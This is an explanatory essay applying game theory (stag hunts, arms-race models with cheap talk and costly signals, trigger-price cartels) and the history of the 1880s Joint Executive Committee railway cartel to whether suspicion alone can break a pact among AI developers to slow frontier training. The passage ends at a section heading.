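# Can suspicion of hidden hostility split a coalition of AI developers or AI agents before anyone defects?

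## When cooperation depends on members whose conduct is hidden

A coalition is a group whose members gain by acting together, though any of them could stop cooperating. States form coalitions to limit weapons or fight a common enemy, and companies form them to keep prices high. In many coalitions, members cannot see what the others do in private and have to guess. The question is whether the fear that a member is secretly hostile can by itself end cooperation before anyone has broken the terms.

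Suppose that four frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, promise one another to slow their training for a year. Each would rather slow down together than race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence, points out that governments can easily observe the construction of data centres on that scale. What the chips inside are doing is harder to see. If one developer hears that another has bought many more chips, the buyer may be cheating, but it may also have more customers to serve or want spare capacity in case another developer cheats. The 2026 pledges to slow frontier AI development have made this a practical problem.

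### Defecting, withdrawing and disagreeing

Defection means breaking the agreed terms for gain, as when a developer trains a bigger model during the slowdown to win the market. Defection is covert if the other members cannot see it. A hostile member is one that would break the terms for gain even if it were sure that everyone else was keeping them.

Precautionary withdrawal means stopping cooperation out of fear that another member is hostile. A developer that resumes training for this reason wanted the agreement to hold, and would return to it if someone could settle its doubts. In open disagreement, a member says that the terms are too strict, or that the danger is smaller than the others believe, and argues for new terms or leaves. This can also cause a split, meaning the end of joint cooperation, whether members withdraw or form rival groups. Suspicion plays no part in this kind of split,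 because nobody has to guess at anyone's motives.

Defection and precautionary withdrawal look the same to the other members of a coalition. If one member resumes training because it fears the others are cheating, they see a broken promise, and a cheat would give the same explanation. Even voicing the fear is risky. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), a standard work in international relations, illustrates this with Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them keep their posts. Although every hunter prefers venison, one may leave to chase a rabbit because he misunderstands the situation, cannot control an impulse, or fears that another hunter is unreliable. If he voices that fear, the others begin to expect him to leave, which makes them more likely to leave and gives him more reason to do so.

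People also tend to read an innocent party's alarm as a sign of guilt. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, at which Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection proved Soviet aggressiveness, although a Soviet Union that was merely frightened would have objected too. The opposite mistake is also possible, because the suspected member is sometimes hostile. In Jervis's account, British leaders of the 1930s took Hitler for an insecure man with limited grievances, and their conciliation helped destroy Europe.

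### Where belief decides the outcome

Fear can do damage only if a member's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Two standard games illustrate the difference between choices that depend on those expectations and choices that don't. Below, each player ranks the outcomes from most preferred (1) to least preferred (4).

| Outcome for a player | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
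| Both cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 2 | 1 |
| Both defect | 3 | 3 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 4 | 4 |

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, defecting is better whatever the other player does. Even a member who trusts its partner completely will defect, so there is no cooperation for suspicion to undermine. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice. Two players with identical, peaceable preferences can therefore both cooperate or both defect, depending on what each expects the other to do.

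Repeated play can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something close to a stag hunt, as Jervis notes. Suppose each player gets 3 points a round when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. After every round there is a 90% chance of another, so play lasts ten rounds on average. Each player either cooperates until the other cheats and then defects for good, or defects from the start. On average, two conditional cooperators get 30 points each over the whole game. A steady defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 14, from 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after, and the conditional cooperator gets 9. Two steady defectors get 10 each. These four totals rank in the same order as the payoffs in a stag hunt.

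This works only if the victim notices. If the cheating stays hidden for seven rounds, the cheater's expected total rises to about 31, more than the 30 from honest cooperation, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. So hidden conduct frightens members who would like to cooperate, and if it stays hidden long enough, it also gives them a reason to cheat.

Researchers disagree about which game describes a race between states to build advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, their name for the stag hunt. They argue that if building superintelligence risks war, loss of control or a domestic seizure of power, a state confident that its rival will hold back does best to hold back too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2026) titled their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum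 LessWrong, disputes that label and lets readers set their own probability of catastrophe.

Whether suspicion can matter depends on how bad losing control of AI would be compared with the value of winning safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states that each either pause or race, with a 15% risk that a racing winner loses control of what it builds. I applied its formulas to two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and above about 8.9 times, pausing is. Between those values is what the preprint calls the Trust world, where both states prefer a joint pause but each fears pausing alone. For equal states, suspicion can change the outcome only there.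 Unequal states may also end up in a world the preprint calls Subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races, so the leader's suspicions would be correct. The boundaries shift a good deal with the assumptions, and the states in the model choose only once.

### How much trust a coalition needs

The least trust that makes cooperating worthwhile is easy to calculate for a stag hunt that succeeds only if everyone cooperates. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) has language models play such a game with convenient payoffs. Each player gets 10 if all cooperate. A player who stays out gets 3 regardless, and one who cooperates while anyone else stays out gets 0.

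Let the group have n members, and let p be the probability that a member assigns to each other member cooperating. If the others decide independently, all n − 1 of them cooperate with probability p^(n−1). Cooperating is then worth 10 × p^(n−1) on average and staying out is worth 3, so a member should cooperate when

p^(n−1) ≥ 0.3

The smallest p that satisfies this, the trust threshold, is 0.30 for two members, 0.67 for four and 0.79 for six. Two partners can sensibly cooperate even if each thinks the other will probably let it down. In a group of six, a member who gives each colleague a three-in-four chance of holding firm should stay out, because the chance that all five will is less than a quarter. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect that more players would leave less room for a pause in their own model.

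The chance that a colleague cooperates, p, depends on fear as well as hostility, and this matters most for a coalition under suspicion. Suppose each of four members thinks any other has a 10% chance of being hostile. If only hostile members fail to cooperate, p is 0.9 and cooperating is worth about 7.3, far more than the 3 from leaving. Now suppose each member also thinks a colleague who isn't hostile has a 30% chance of withdrawing out of fear. Then p falls to 0.63, cooperating is worth 2.5, and everyone should leave, even though nobody's estimate of hostility has changed. It is harder to explain where the 30% might come from and how a small doubt can grow into it step by step.

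Assuming that members decide independently and that the project needs all of them raises the threshold. If the same rumour would scare them all off together, the threshold falls back towards 0.30. If any three of the four were enough to earn the 10, the threshold for four would drop from 0.67 to about 0.36. That is a good reason to design agreements that can survive a single departure.

The payoffs matter as much as the numbers do. Jervis thinks that the cost of being exploited, of cooperating while another defects, drives these situations more strongly than anything else. A hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to go after the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. Changing only the payoff for cooperating while another member stays out, and leaving the 10 and the 3 alone, gives these thresholds:

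| Payoff for cooperating while another stays out | 2 members | 4 members | 6 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a mild loss) | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0 (as above) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| −10 (a disaster) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

A coalition can therefore hold together better by making betrayal survivable, without anyone becoming more trustworthy. Jervis's example is a scheme of the 1970s to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. He assumes that all of them were willing to stay if most of the others stayed, but that in a mass exodus all wanted to be among the first out, since late leavers would get less. Paying people who leave could thus persuade them to stay. (Jervis files the case under the prisoner's dilemma, though on his own description it is closer to a stag hunt.)

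Raising the value of success also helps. Katzke and Futerman argue that because a race to superintelligence would be so much worse than joint restraint, the critical probability is low and verification, meaning checks on whether others are complying, could be far from perfect. That follows if the dangers are as large as they believe. But in one of their own illustrations, a state builds superintelligence because it sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds and a 20% chance that a rival will build if it holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% sure that its rival would do the same. If it put the danger of building at 40%, it would need to be only 60% sure.

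### The security dilemma

In the stag hunt, a frightened member only leaves, but in many real coalitions its precautions threaten the others. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) named this problem. Groups that live side by side with no authority above them must worry about attack, so they acquire power to protect themselves. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst too, even if no group wants conquest.

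Jervis contrasts international politics with ordinary life, where putting bars on your windows alarms only burglars. Britain before 1914 needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. A developer that quietly prepares a large training run, to launch only if the others cheat, is in a similar position because a developer planning to cheat would need the same preparation.

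Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether others can tell defensive steps from offensive ones. If they can, a member can protect itself without frightening anybody. The second is whether offence has the advantage over defence, which depends partly on whether there is an advantage in striking first. He compares the armies and navies of 1914. Armies on both sides believed that whoever moved first could break up the enemy's mobilization, so they rushed to attack. The navies served the same hostile governments, but mines, submarines and coastal guns made attack unattractive, so each fleet prepared to defend itself. This is a single example that Jervis chose to illustrate his theory, but it does suggest that the same level of suspicion can lead to very different results. Among AI developers, offence has the advantage when a short head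 start would settle the contest. It is then too dangerous for a member to wait for proof that another has cheated.

Three remedies may work. Monitoring lets members see one another's conduct, so that p rests on evidence. Commitments change what a member stands to gain or lose by leaving, though Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise between states could outweigh a threat to survival. Reputation lets members judge one another by past behaviour when they can't see present conduct, but it can also count against a member. After 1871 Bismarck wanted the other powers' help in preserving the status quo, and his earlier wars had left them slow to believe him.

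## A model in which a small chance of hostility makes everyone arm

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, asked whether a small fear of the other side can reinforce itself even among people who reason carefully. In his example, a homeowner hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling adds that two business partners are in the same position if each could run off with the joint assets and suspects the other of planning to.

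In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), Schelling's chapter on this problem begins with a model in which fear does not build up. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through accident, irrationality or a real preference for war, and both sides know these odds. If the odds are 20% each, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If they are 80% each, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The better choice switches at 50%, and fear does not gradually make an attack more likely above or below that point. If both sides can see that 20% is too low to justify an attack, neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear.

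Schelling did get a gradual build-up by giving each side an imperfect warning system. A side that grows more afraid of missing an attack makes its alarm more sensitive, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so the other side makes its alarm more sensitive too. Both would be safer with less sensitive alarms, but neither can see how the other has set its own. Schelling therefore suggests that a side limit its power to cheat, and do so where the other side can see it. For example, two distrustful partners might keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, and if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

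### How fear spreads from a few hostile types

In Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the build-up happens without any faulty alarms because neither side knows the other's motives. Two players decide once, at the same moment, whether to arm. A player's payoff depends on its cost of arming, c, its gain from being the only one armed, m (the paper writes μ), and its loss from being the only one unarmed, d.

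| | The other arms | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| It arms | −c | m − c |
| It does not | −d | 0 |

Both players know m and d, but each knows only its own c. The cost c can include anything that makes a leader reluctant to arm, such as wanting to spend the money on relieving poverty. Among AI developers, "arming" could mean secretly resuming training during an agreed slowdown.

Let p be the chance that the other player arms. Arming is then worth (1 − p)m − c on average, and staying unarmed is worth −pd. A player should therefore arm when

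c < m + (d − m)p

A player with c below m arms even if p is zero, so it is hostile in the sense of the previous section. A player with c between m and d faces a stag hunt, because it prefers peace but wants to arm if the other player does.

Suppose that costs are spread evenly from 0.9 to 5, with m = 1 and d = 10. Only the 2.4% of types with costs below 1 are hostile. Everyone knows that these types will arm, so p is at least 2.4%.

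| Round of reasoning | Chance that the other arms | Arming pays for costs below | Share of types that arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 1.22 | 7.8% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 1.70 | 19.5% |
| 4 | 19.5% | 2.76 | 45% |
| 5 | 45% | 5.08 | 100% |

A player with a cost of 3 would not arm against a 2.4% chance of hostility, or even against a 19.5% chance that the other player will arm. It arms because it can work out what slightly less peaceable players will do, and what others will do in response to them. The players go through every round of this reasoning before anyone acts. Both then arm and incur the cost c without any benefit, even though more than 97% of types would prefer that nobody armed.

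Baliga and Sjöström's general result concerns costs that start at zero and stop somewhere below d. Let F(c) be the share of types whose cost is c or less. If

F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c

then there is only one equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone), and in it every type arms. This is true however small m is, as long as it is above zero. With d = 10, at least 10% of types must have a cost of 1 or less, at least 20% a cost of 2 or less, and so on. Costs that run evenly from zero always meet the condition. If some range of costs fails it, a small enough m allows an equilibrium in which some types stay unarmed. The illustration fails it below 0.9, where it has no types at all. Everyone still arms when m = 1, but if m fell below 0.9 there would be no hostile types to start the process.

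The result depends on a spread of attitudes as well as on a few hostile types. Baliga and Sjöström contrast their model with one that the political scientist Andrew Kydd published in 1997, which has only greedy states that want war and security seekers that want peace. If greedy states are rare enough in Kydd's model, security seekers have no reason to arm. The illustration behaves the same way if 2.4% of types are hostile and all the others have a cost of 3. Arming is then worthwhile only for types with costs below 1.22, and none of the non-hostile types are near that threshold, so the fear doesn't spread. It spreads only if some members are almost hostile and others are almost as wary as those.

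For arming to spread, each player must also be unsure of the other's cost. Suppose everyone knows that one player's cost is 3. A 2.4% chance that the other player is hostile doesn't justify arming at that cost, so the known player can stay unarmed. The other player can see this, so unless it is hostile, it can stay unarmed too. Both might still arm if each expected the other to, but arming is no longer inevitable. The same is true for any known cost above 1.22, which covers 92% of types. In a two-member coalition, inspecting one member can therefore be enough to stop the spread, though it doesn't protect that member from a partner who really is hostile.

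### The loss from being caught unarmed

If d is 4 instead of 10 and everything else stays the same, including the 2.4% of hostile types, the share that arms rises from 2.4% to 4.2%, then 5.5%, then 6.5%, and gradually approaches 9.1% without passing it.

When the chance that the other side will arm rises by one percentage point, the cost below which arming pays rises by (d − m)/100. Since costs cover a range of 4.1, the share of types that arm then rises by (d − m)/4.1 percentage points, which is 2.2 if d is 10 and 0.73 if d is 4. Each round adds more types than the last if this figure is above 1 and fewer if it is below 1. With these costs, it equals 1 when d is 5.1.

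The share of hostile types has much less influence. In the table, the highest cost stays at 5 and m stays at 1, while the lowest cost varies to make hostile types rarer or more common.

| Share of types that are hostile | Share that arms if d = 4 | Share that arms if d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 1% | 100% |
| 2.4% | 9% | 100% |
| 20% | 50% | 100% |

With d at 10, making hostile types ten times rarer than in the original example only delays the point at which everyone arms, by three rounds of reasoning. With d at 4, hostile types affect how many others arm, but half of all types stay unarmed even when a fifth are hostile. This sharpens Jervis's point about the cost of being exploited. A coalition that vets its members carefully could still unravel if being cheated would ruin a member, unless the vetting removes all doubt.

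### What costless messages can do

The players might talk before they decide. Messages that are free to send and bind nobody are called cheap talk, and AI agents exchange them too, as in the stag hunt of El Mir and colleagues. It is not obvious that such messages could help, because every player, hostile or not, wants the other to stay unarmed and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if players with low costs of arming say "Hawk" and those with high costs say "Dove", both still arm with certainty.

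They found another arrangement that works, in which the most aggressive and the most peaceful players send the same message. Solving their equations for costs that run evenly from 0 to 5, with d = 10 and m = 0.01, gives these groups:

| Type | Cost of arming | Share of types | Message | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.19 | 4% | Dove | Arms |
| Fairly tough | 0.19 to 0.43 | 5% | Hawk | Stays unarmed only if the other also said Hawk |
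| Normal | Above 0.43 | 91% | Dove | Stays unarmed only if the other also said Dove |

Very tough players pose as doves because they want to arm against an unarmed opponent. Normal players say Dove because Hawk would nearly always lead to an arms race. Fairly tough players say Hawk because they don't much mind arming and care most about not being unarmed against an armed opponent. A player with an arming cost of 0.3 loses about 0.29 on average by saying Hawk, which usually leads both sides to arm, and about 0.40 by saying Dove and then trusting the other side.

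After both players have said Dove, each knows that the other isn't fairly tough. About 4% of players who say Dove are very tough and will arm. That risk makes arming worthwhile only for a player whose cost of arming is below 0.42, and every normal player's cost is at least 0.43. Suspicion doesn't spread to the normal players because the fairly tough players, who would have passed it on, have already identified themselves. Without messages, everyone would arm. With them, neither side arms 84% of the time, both arm 9% of the time, and only one arms 7% of the time.

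The paper proves that making m, and with it the share of hostile types, small enough brings the chance of an arms race as close to zero as one likes, but this can require a very small share. In this example, 0.2% of types are hostile. If 2% were, both sides would stay unarmed only 58% of the time. For both to stay unarmed 98% of the time, the share would have to be about 0.002%.

The theorem shows only that talk can prevent an arms race. If both players ignore messages, neither has any reason to choose its words carefully, and everyone arms as before. Baliga and Sjöström also describe a worse equilibrium with the same three groups, in which the players avoid an arms race only about half the time when m is small. And they show that any talk that sometimes prevents a race must sometimes leave a peaceful player unarmed against a hostile one. Their example is the 1935 naval accord, in which Hitler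 agreed to limit his fleet to 35% of Britain's with no intention of complying.

### An outsider who raises the alarm

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds a third person to the game. Two leaders, A and B, each choose whether to arm. An extremist in A's country knows A's cost of arming and wants A to arm and B to stay unarmed. He can only make a public statement, and everyone knows what he wants, but his statements can still make both leaders arm.

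In the illustration with d = 4, 9% of types arm if there is no extremist. The extremist raises the alarm only if A's cost is between 1.85 and 3.27. Leaders in this range are waverers, who would otherwise stay unarmed but will arm if B probably will. With any other type of leader, an alarm would frighten B without changing what A does. When B hears the alarm, B concludes that A will arm, and arms too unless B's cost is above 4. B is therefore 76% likely to arm, which is enough to make A arm, as B expected.

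B also becomes more likely to arm if the extremist says nothing, because B then learns that A isn't a waverer. A must be either very peaceful or fairly ready to arm, and B now puts the chance that A will arm at 35%. B's chance of arming rises from 9% to 28%. Counting both cases, A arms 58% of the time and B 45%, although neither is any more hostile than before.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that leaders of every type, including hostile ones, would be better off without the extremist. The two leaders might agree to disregard him, and there is also an equilibrium in which everyone does. But each leader would urge the other to stay calm whatever he planned to do himself, so the appeal reveals nothing about his plans. A leader who does not react may also look weak at home, and if looking weak is damaging enough, the peaceful equilibrium disappears. They cite the December 2001 attack on the Indian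 Parliament by militants who, they write, were sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilized, and Pakistan's president, who had been trying to suppress such groups, moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

An alarm works this way only if each side's arming gives the other more reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, found in a bargaining model that this happens when conflict does each side little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, one side's aggression makes the other back down, and a hawkish extremist has no influence. A slowdown among AI developers could be vulnerable to this manipulation if a short lead were decisive. Someone who wanted the slowdown to end and had inside knowledge of one developer could frighten the others with a public accusation and so push that developer into resuming.

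### Gestures that a hostile party would find too costly

Kydd's main result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are willing to take bigger risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy parties are. A hostile party gains less from being trusted, so a peaceful party will make some risky gestures that a hostile one won't. Kydd's 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* develops this into a general account of how rational states come to trust or distrust one another.

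The arming game can illustrate the idea, though the numbers are not Kydd's. With d = 10, m = 1 and arming costs from 0.9 to 5, as before, everyone arms by default. Now suppose each player can first make a public gesture, such as scrapping useful equipment, that lowers its payoff by 1.1. If both make the gesture, both can stay unarmed. Otherwise both arm. A hostile player would gain at most 1 by making the gesture, the value of being the only one armed, so it doesn't make one. A player with an arming cost of 3 saves 3 if neither side arms, so it will make the gesture as long as the other side is likely to do the same. In equilibrium, 93% of types make the gesture, and 87% of the time neither side arms.

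If the gesture cost much less than 1, hostile players would make it too, so it would not show that a player was peaceful. If it cost more than about 1.5, too few peaceful players would risk it, and the willing ones would then give up too. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the same range, in which a signal is costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk. They tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it. But losing money in a laboratory is a mild penalty, and the range narrows as the penalty for misplaced trust grows.

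In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd discusses Mikhail Gorbachev's effort to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. Observers may be harder to persuade than the theory assumes. In *Quick on the Draw*, Kim (2022) ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of the American public and found that people took other states' aggressive acts as proof of deep hostility but doubted the sincerity of conciliatory ones. If leaders react as the public does, a peaceful party has to make a larger sacrifice to be believed, possibly larger than it is willing to make.

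Kydd's book also argues that most spirals of hostility probably don't trap parties who would all have kept the peace. The older view of the First World War, by contrast, blames misunderstanding. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) cites the British Foreign Secretary Edward Grey, who wrote in 1925 that each side had interpreted the other's arms purchases as hostile. Grey had helped make the policy he was describing, so he had a motive to blame misunderstanding.

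### When the assumptions fail

The arming game has two players, who decide once and agree about the odds. A coalition of AI developers would probably have more members, who decide repeatedly and disagree about the odds.

Fear can spread further in a larger group, for the same reason that more members raise the trust threshold. Suppose there are four players, and an unarmed player loses d if any of the other three arms. With d = 4, the share of types that arm rises to 74%, compared with 9% when there are two players. Only the types that would never arm, and a few others close to them, stay unarmed. If a player instead loses d only when at least two rivals arm, the share stops at 2.6%, barely above the share of hostile types.

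Players who decide repeatedly can punish anyone who arms. They can also start with small risks and learn from how the others behave. But a hostile player can behave well until the stakes are high enough to make cheating worthwhile, so a good record is only partly reassuring.

The assumption about shared odds may matter most where outsiders know little. Suppose that in the two-player game with d = 4, only 2.4% of types are hostile, but everyone believes that 20% are and that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 5. Each player then expects the other to arm half the time, and arms if its own cost is below 2.5. As a result, 39% of types arm, more than four times as many as would if the players knew the true odds. The players' reasoning is sound given their beliefs, and an accurate count of hostile members would be enough to keep most of those who arm from doing so.

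The players also have to follow the reasoning to the end. Jervis blamed spirals partly on statesmen who did not understand them, but Baliga and Sjöström's players arm because they understand each other's reasoning perfectly. In the example with d = 10, players who stopped reasoning after the second round in the table would arm 7.8% of the time. A leader who does not consider what a nervous rival expects a third party to think may therefore keep the peace longer than a better strategist would.

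## A railway cartel and the price wars that false alarms can cause

The players in Baliga and Sjöström's arming game decide once, while the members of the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel, decided every week from 1880 to 1886. Their cooperation collapsed and recovered several times. The cartel fixed the price of carrying grain, flour and provisions from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. This was legal because Congress did not pass the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, until 1890.

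### What the railways could see

The cartel's main members were the New York Central, which ran to New York, the Pennsylvania, which ran to Philadelphia, and the Baltimore and Ohio. Railways were expensive to build but cheap to run, so each line could gain by undercutting the others and taking their grain. If they all did so, none could pay for its tracks. Glenn Ellison, an MIT economist who has reanalysed the cartel's records, explained in a 2022 lecture that the railways hired Albert Fink, the leading cartel consultant of the day, to prevent this. Fink announced an official rate every week. The cartel also allotted each railway a share of the traffic out of Chicago (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013, *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*).

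Fink paid men to count the cars leaving the Chicago yards. Each car had its railway's name on the side, so the members could know every line's traffic and market share. But they could not see what shippers actually paid, so a railway could keep to the official rate in public and privately give a large shipper a discount.

A secret discount would show up only as extra traffic, and traffic also shifted for innocent reasons. If the Pennsylvania carried far more than its share one week, it might have been cheating, or shippers might have had more grain bound for Philadelphia. A railway whose own share had dropped might suspect all the others at once. Total traffic also varied widely, averaging about 25,000 tons a week but ranging from under 5,000 to over 76,000. From November to late April, ice closed the Great Lakes, the cheapest route for moving grain east.

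When a price war broke out, the official rate itself fell. Before the first war in the records, it had mostly been between 30 and 40 cents per 100 pounds. It then dropped to 16 cents within a week, although the cost of hauling grain can't have halved in that time. At its lowest it was about 12 cents, and Ellison thinks the railways were losing money at that rate. Later it jumped back up.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

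*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) showed that a cartel can go through price wars and then resume cooperation even when nobody cheats, although the natural explanation is that somebody cheated and the others retaliated.

In their model, several firms make an identical product. Each decides how much to produce and sees the market price, but not what the others produce. The price depends on total output and on random changes in demand, which no firm can observe directly. A low price could therefore mean that someone has overproduced or that buyers wanted less. (The railways had the opposite problem, with visible quantities and hidden prices, but Green and Porter point out that firms could watch their market shares instead.) The firms agree on a rule:

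1. Each firm produces its share of a restricted total, which keeps the price high.
2. If the price falls below an agreed trigger price, every firm switches to the output it would choose if there were no agreement.
3. The firms continue like this for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime.
4. They then return to the restricted output.

A firm that overproduces earns more straight away. But its extra output lowers the price and makes a price war more likely, in which every firm would earn less. If the trigger price and the length of the war are right, the expected loss cancels out the gain, and no firm wants to overproduce.

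All the firms can work this out, so each knows that the others have kept to the agreement and that a low price means only that demand was weak. In Green and Porter's words, "no firm ever defects from the cartel." Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, and every firm takes part even though it knows that no other firm has cheated.

The firms cannot ignore a low price, even though they know it is a false alarm, meaning a sign of cheating that an innocent member produced. If they did, overproducing would carry no penalty, and every firm would start doing it. A single firm gains nothing by staying out of the price war, because once the others are producing freely, its best choice is to do the same. Unlike the players in Baliga and Sjöström's model, the firms have not become more afraid of each other. They stop cooperating for a while so that cheating never becomes worthwhile.

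The price wars have a cost, which Green and Porter calculate. Let g be a firm's average profit in a normal period and w its average profit in a price war. Let F be the chance in each normal period that the price falls below the trigger although everyone has kept to the agreement. A war lasts T − 1 periods, and β is how much a firm values profit in the next period relative to profit now. The agreement is then worth

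w/(1 − β) + (g − w)/(1 − β + (β − β^T)F)

The first part is what the firm would earn from permanent competition, and the second is what it gains by cooperating. That gain shrinks when false alarms are more common (a higher F) or wars are longer (a higher T). But the firms can't reduce either to zero, because without any risk of a price war they would cheat. According to Green and Porter, such a cartel usually does best by also giving up some profit in normal periods, which makes cheating less tempting and so allows fewer or shorter wars.

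Green and Porter illustrate the model with an industry that has a 2.5% chance of starting a price war in any normal week and fights for ten weeks each time. It would average one war a year and spend about a fifth of its time at war, even though no firm cheats. They write that these figures are close to the estimates for the railways.

Earlier theorists had missed this because they assumed that firms could infer cheating with certainty. James Friedman had proposed that firms respond to suspected cheating by competing forever. Without uncertainty, that threat deters cheating, so no firm ever has to carry it out. But with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm each week, it would end an honest cartel after 40 weeks on average.

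### Did the railways cheat?

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested this idea on 328 weeks of the cartel's records, from January 1880 to April 1886. He estimated how demand for rail freight varied with the official rate and with whether ships could cross the Great Lakes. He rejected the hypothesis that the railways followed one pricing rule throughout, in favor of a model in which they switched between a cooperative rule and a competitive one. Ellison gives the average rate as about 28 cents in cooperative weeks and 16 cents in price wars.

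Porter did not rely on newspapers to identify the price wars. His method estimated which weeks fitted each rule best, and the results often differed from what the press had reported at the time:

| Year | Weeks in the records | Weeks of price war in press reports | Weeks of price war by Porter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 52 | 37 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 4 | 11 |
| 1883 | 52 | 5 | 0 |
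| 1884 | 52 | 30 | 19 |
| 1885 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 328 | 125 | 82 |

Porter's classification explains rates far better than the press reports do, partly because it uses those rates to classify the weeks. An 1893 Senate report provides better support. Mariuzzo and Walsh used it to identify weeks when the cartel departed from the recommended rate, and the result is much closer to Porter's classification than to the newspapers'. Lee and Porter (1984), in *Switching Regression Models with Imperfect Sample Separation Information*, allowed for errors in classifying the weeks and also concluded that the railways had stopped cooperating at times.

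This evidence doesn't settle whether anyone gave secret discounts, because Porter's data contain the official rates, not what shippers paid. His result fits Green and Porter's model, in which no cartel member cheats, but it would also fit a cartel in which real cheating started some of the price wars.

Ellison (1994) looked for the cheating itself. He first accounted for the tendency of unusual demand to continue from one week to the next and of price wars to last for consecutive weeks. He estimated that a cooperative week had a 97% chance of being followed by another, while a week of price war had a 7% chance of being followed by a cooperative one. Rates in cooperative weeks were close to what a monopolist would have charged, so the cartel still made a great deal of money between price wars.

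Ellison then tested what set the price wars off. They were somewhat more likely to start after one railway had taken an unusually large share of the traffic, or after total traffic had been unexpectedly high. Both are signs that a railway might be giving discounts. But the statistical evidence was marginal, and the effect was too small to deter cheating. Ellison said in his lecture that a railway that cheated could gain perhaps 10% in market share while raising the chance of a price war by only a few percentage points, so cheating was in its interest.

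Ellison thinks that Fink may have been too slow to punish, or may have been watching for some sign that the surviving records don't capture. With only eight to eleven price wars to study, it is hard to tell. Ellison also found suggestive evidence of weeks when traffic was higher than normal demand at the official rate could explain, and he concluded that the railways probably did give secret discounts. If so, Green and Porter's model describes the cartel's general pattern of conduct but is wrong to imply that its members never cheated.

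Mariuzzo and Walsh later compared the prices at which New York traders agreed to buy corn for future delivery with the prices corn eventually fetched. Periods of instability in the cartel followed unexpected movements in New York prices, and unusual market shares did not explain them. This supports the idea that false alarms caused some of the price wars, since no railway controlled the New York grain market. It isn't proof, because a sudden change in demand for grain could also have given a railway a new reason to offer discounts.

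Suspicion may not have been the main cause of the breakdowns. In *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, Lobato and Walsh show that a cartel that expects to lose a lot of business to Great Lakes shipping can't keep rates at the most profitable level beforehand, because its members have less future cooperation to lose. On this account, the cartel broke down because everyone could see that the rewards of cooperating would shrink. *The JEC Revisited*, a 2009 article, attributes the breakdowns to the railways' heavy debts. It compares the railways with the express companies of the period, which lent more than they borrowed and whose cartel had no breakdowns. The comparison covers only two cartels, but it suggests that a member under financial pressure may break an agreement it trusts completely.

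There is some evidence that information matters to cartels in other industries too. Levenstein, in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, studied documents left by the American bromine cartel of 1885 to 1914 and found that its success depended partly on what members could observe, what they expected of one another and how well they could design punishments.

### What an alarm proves

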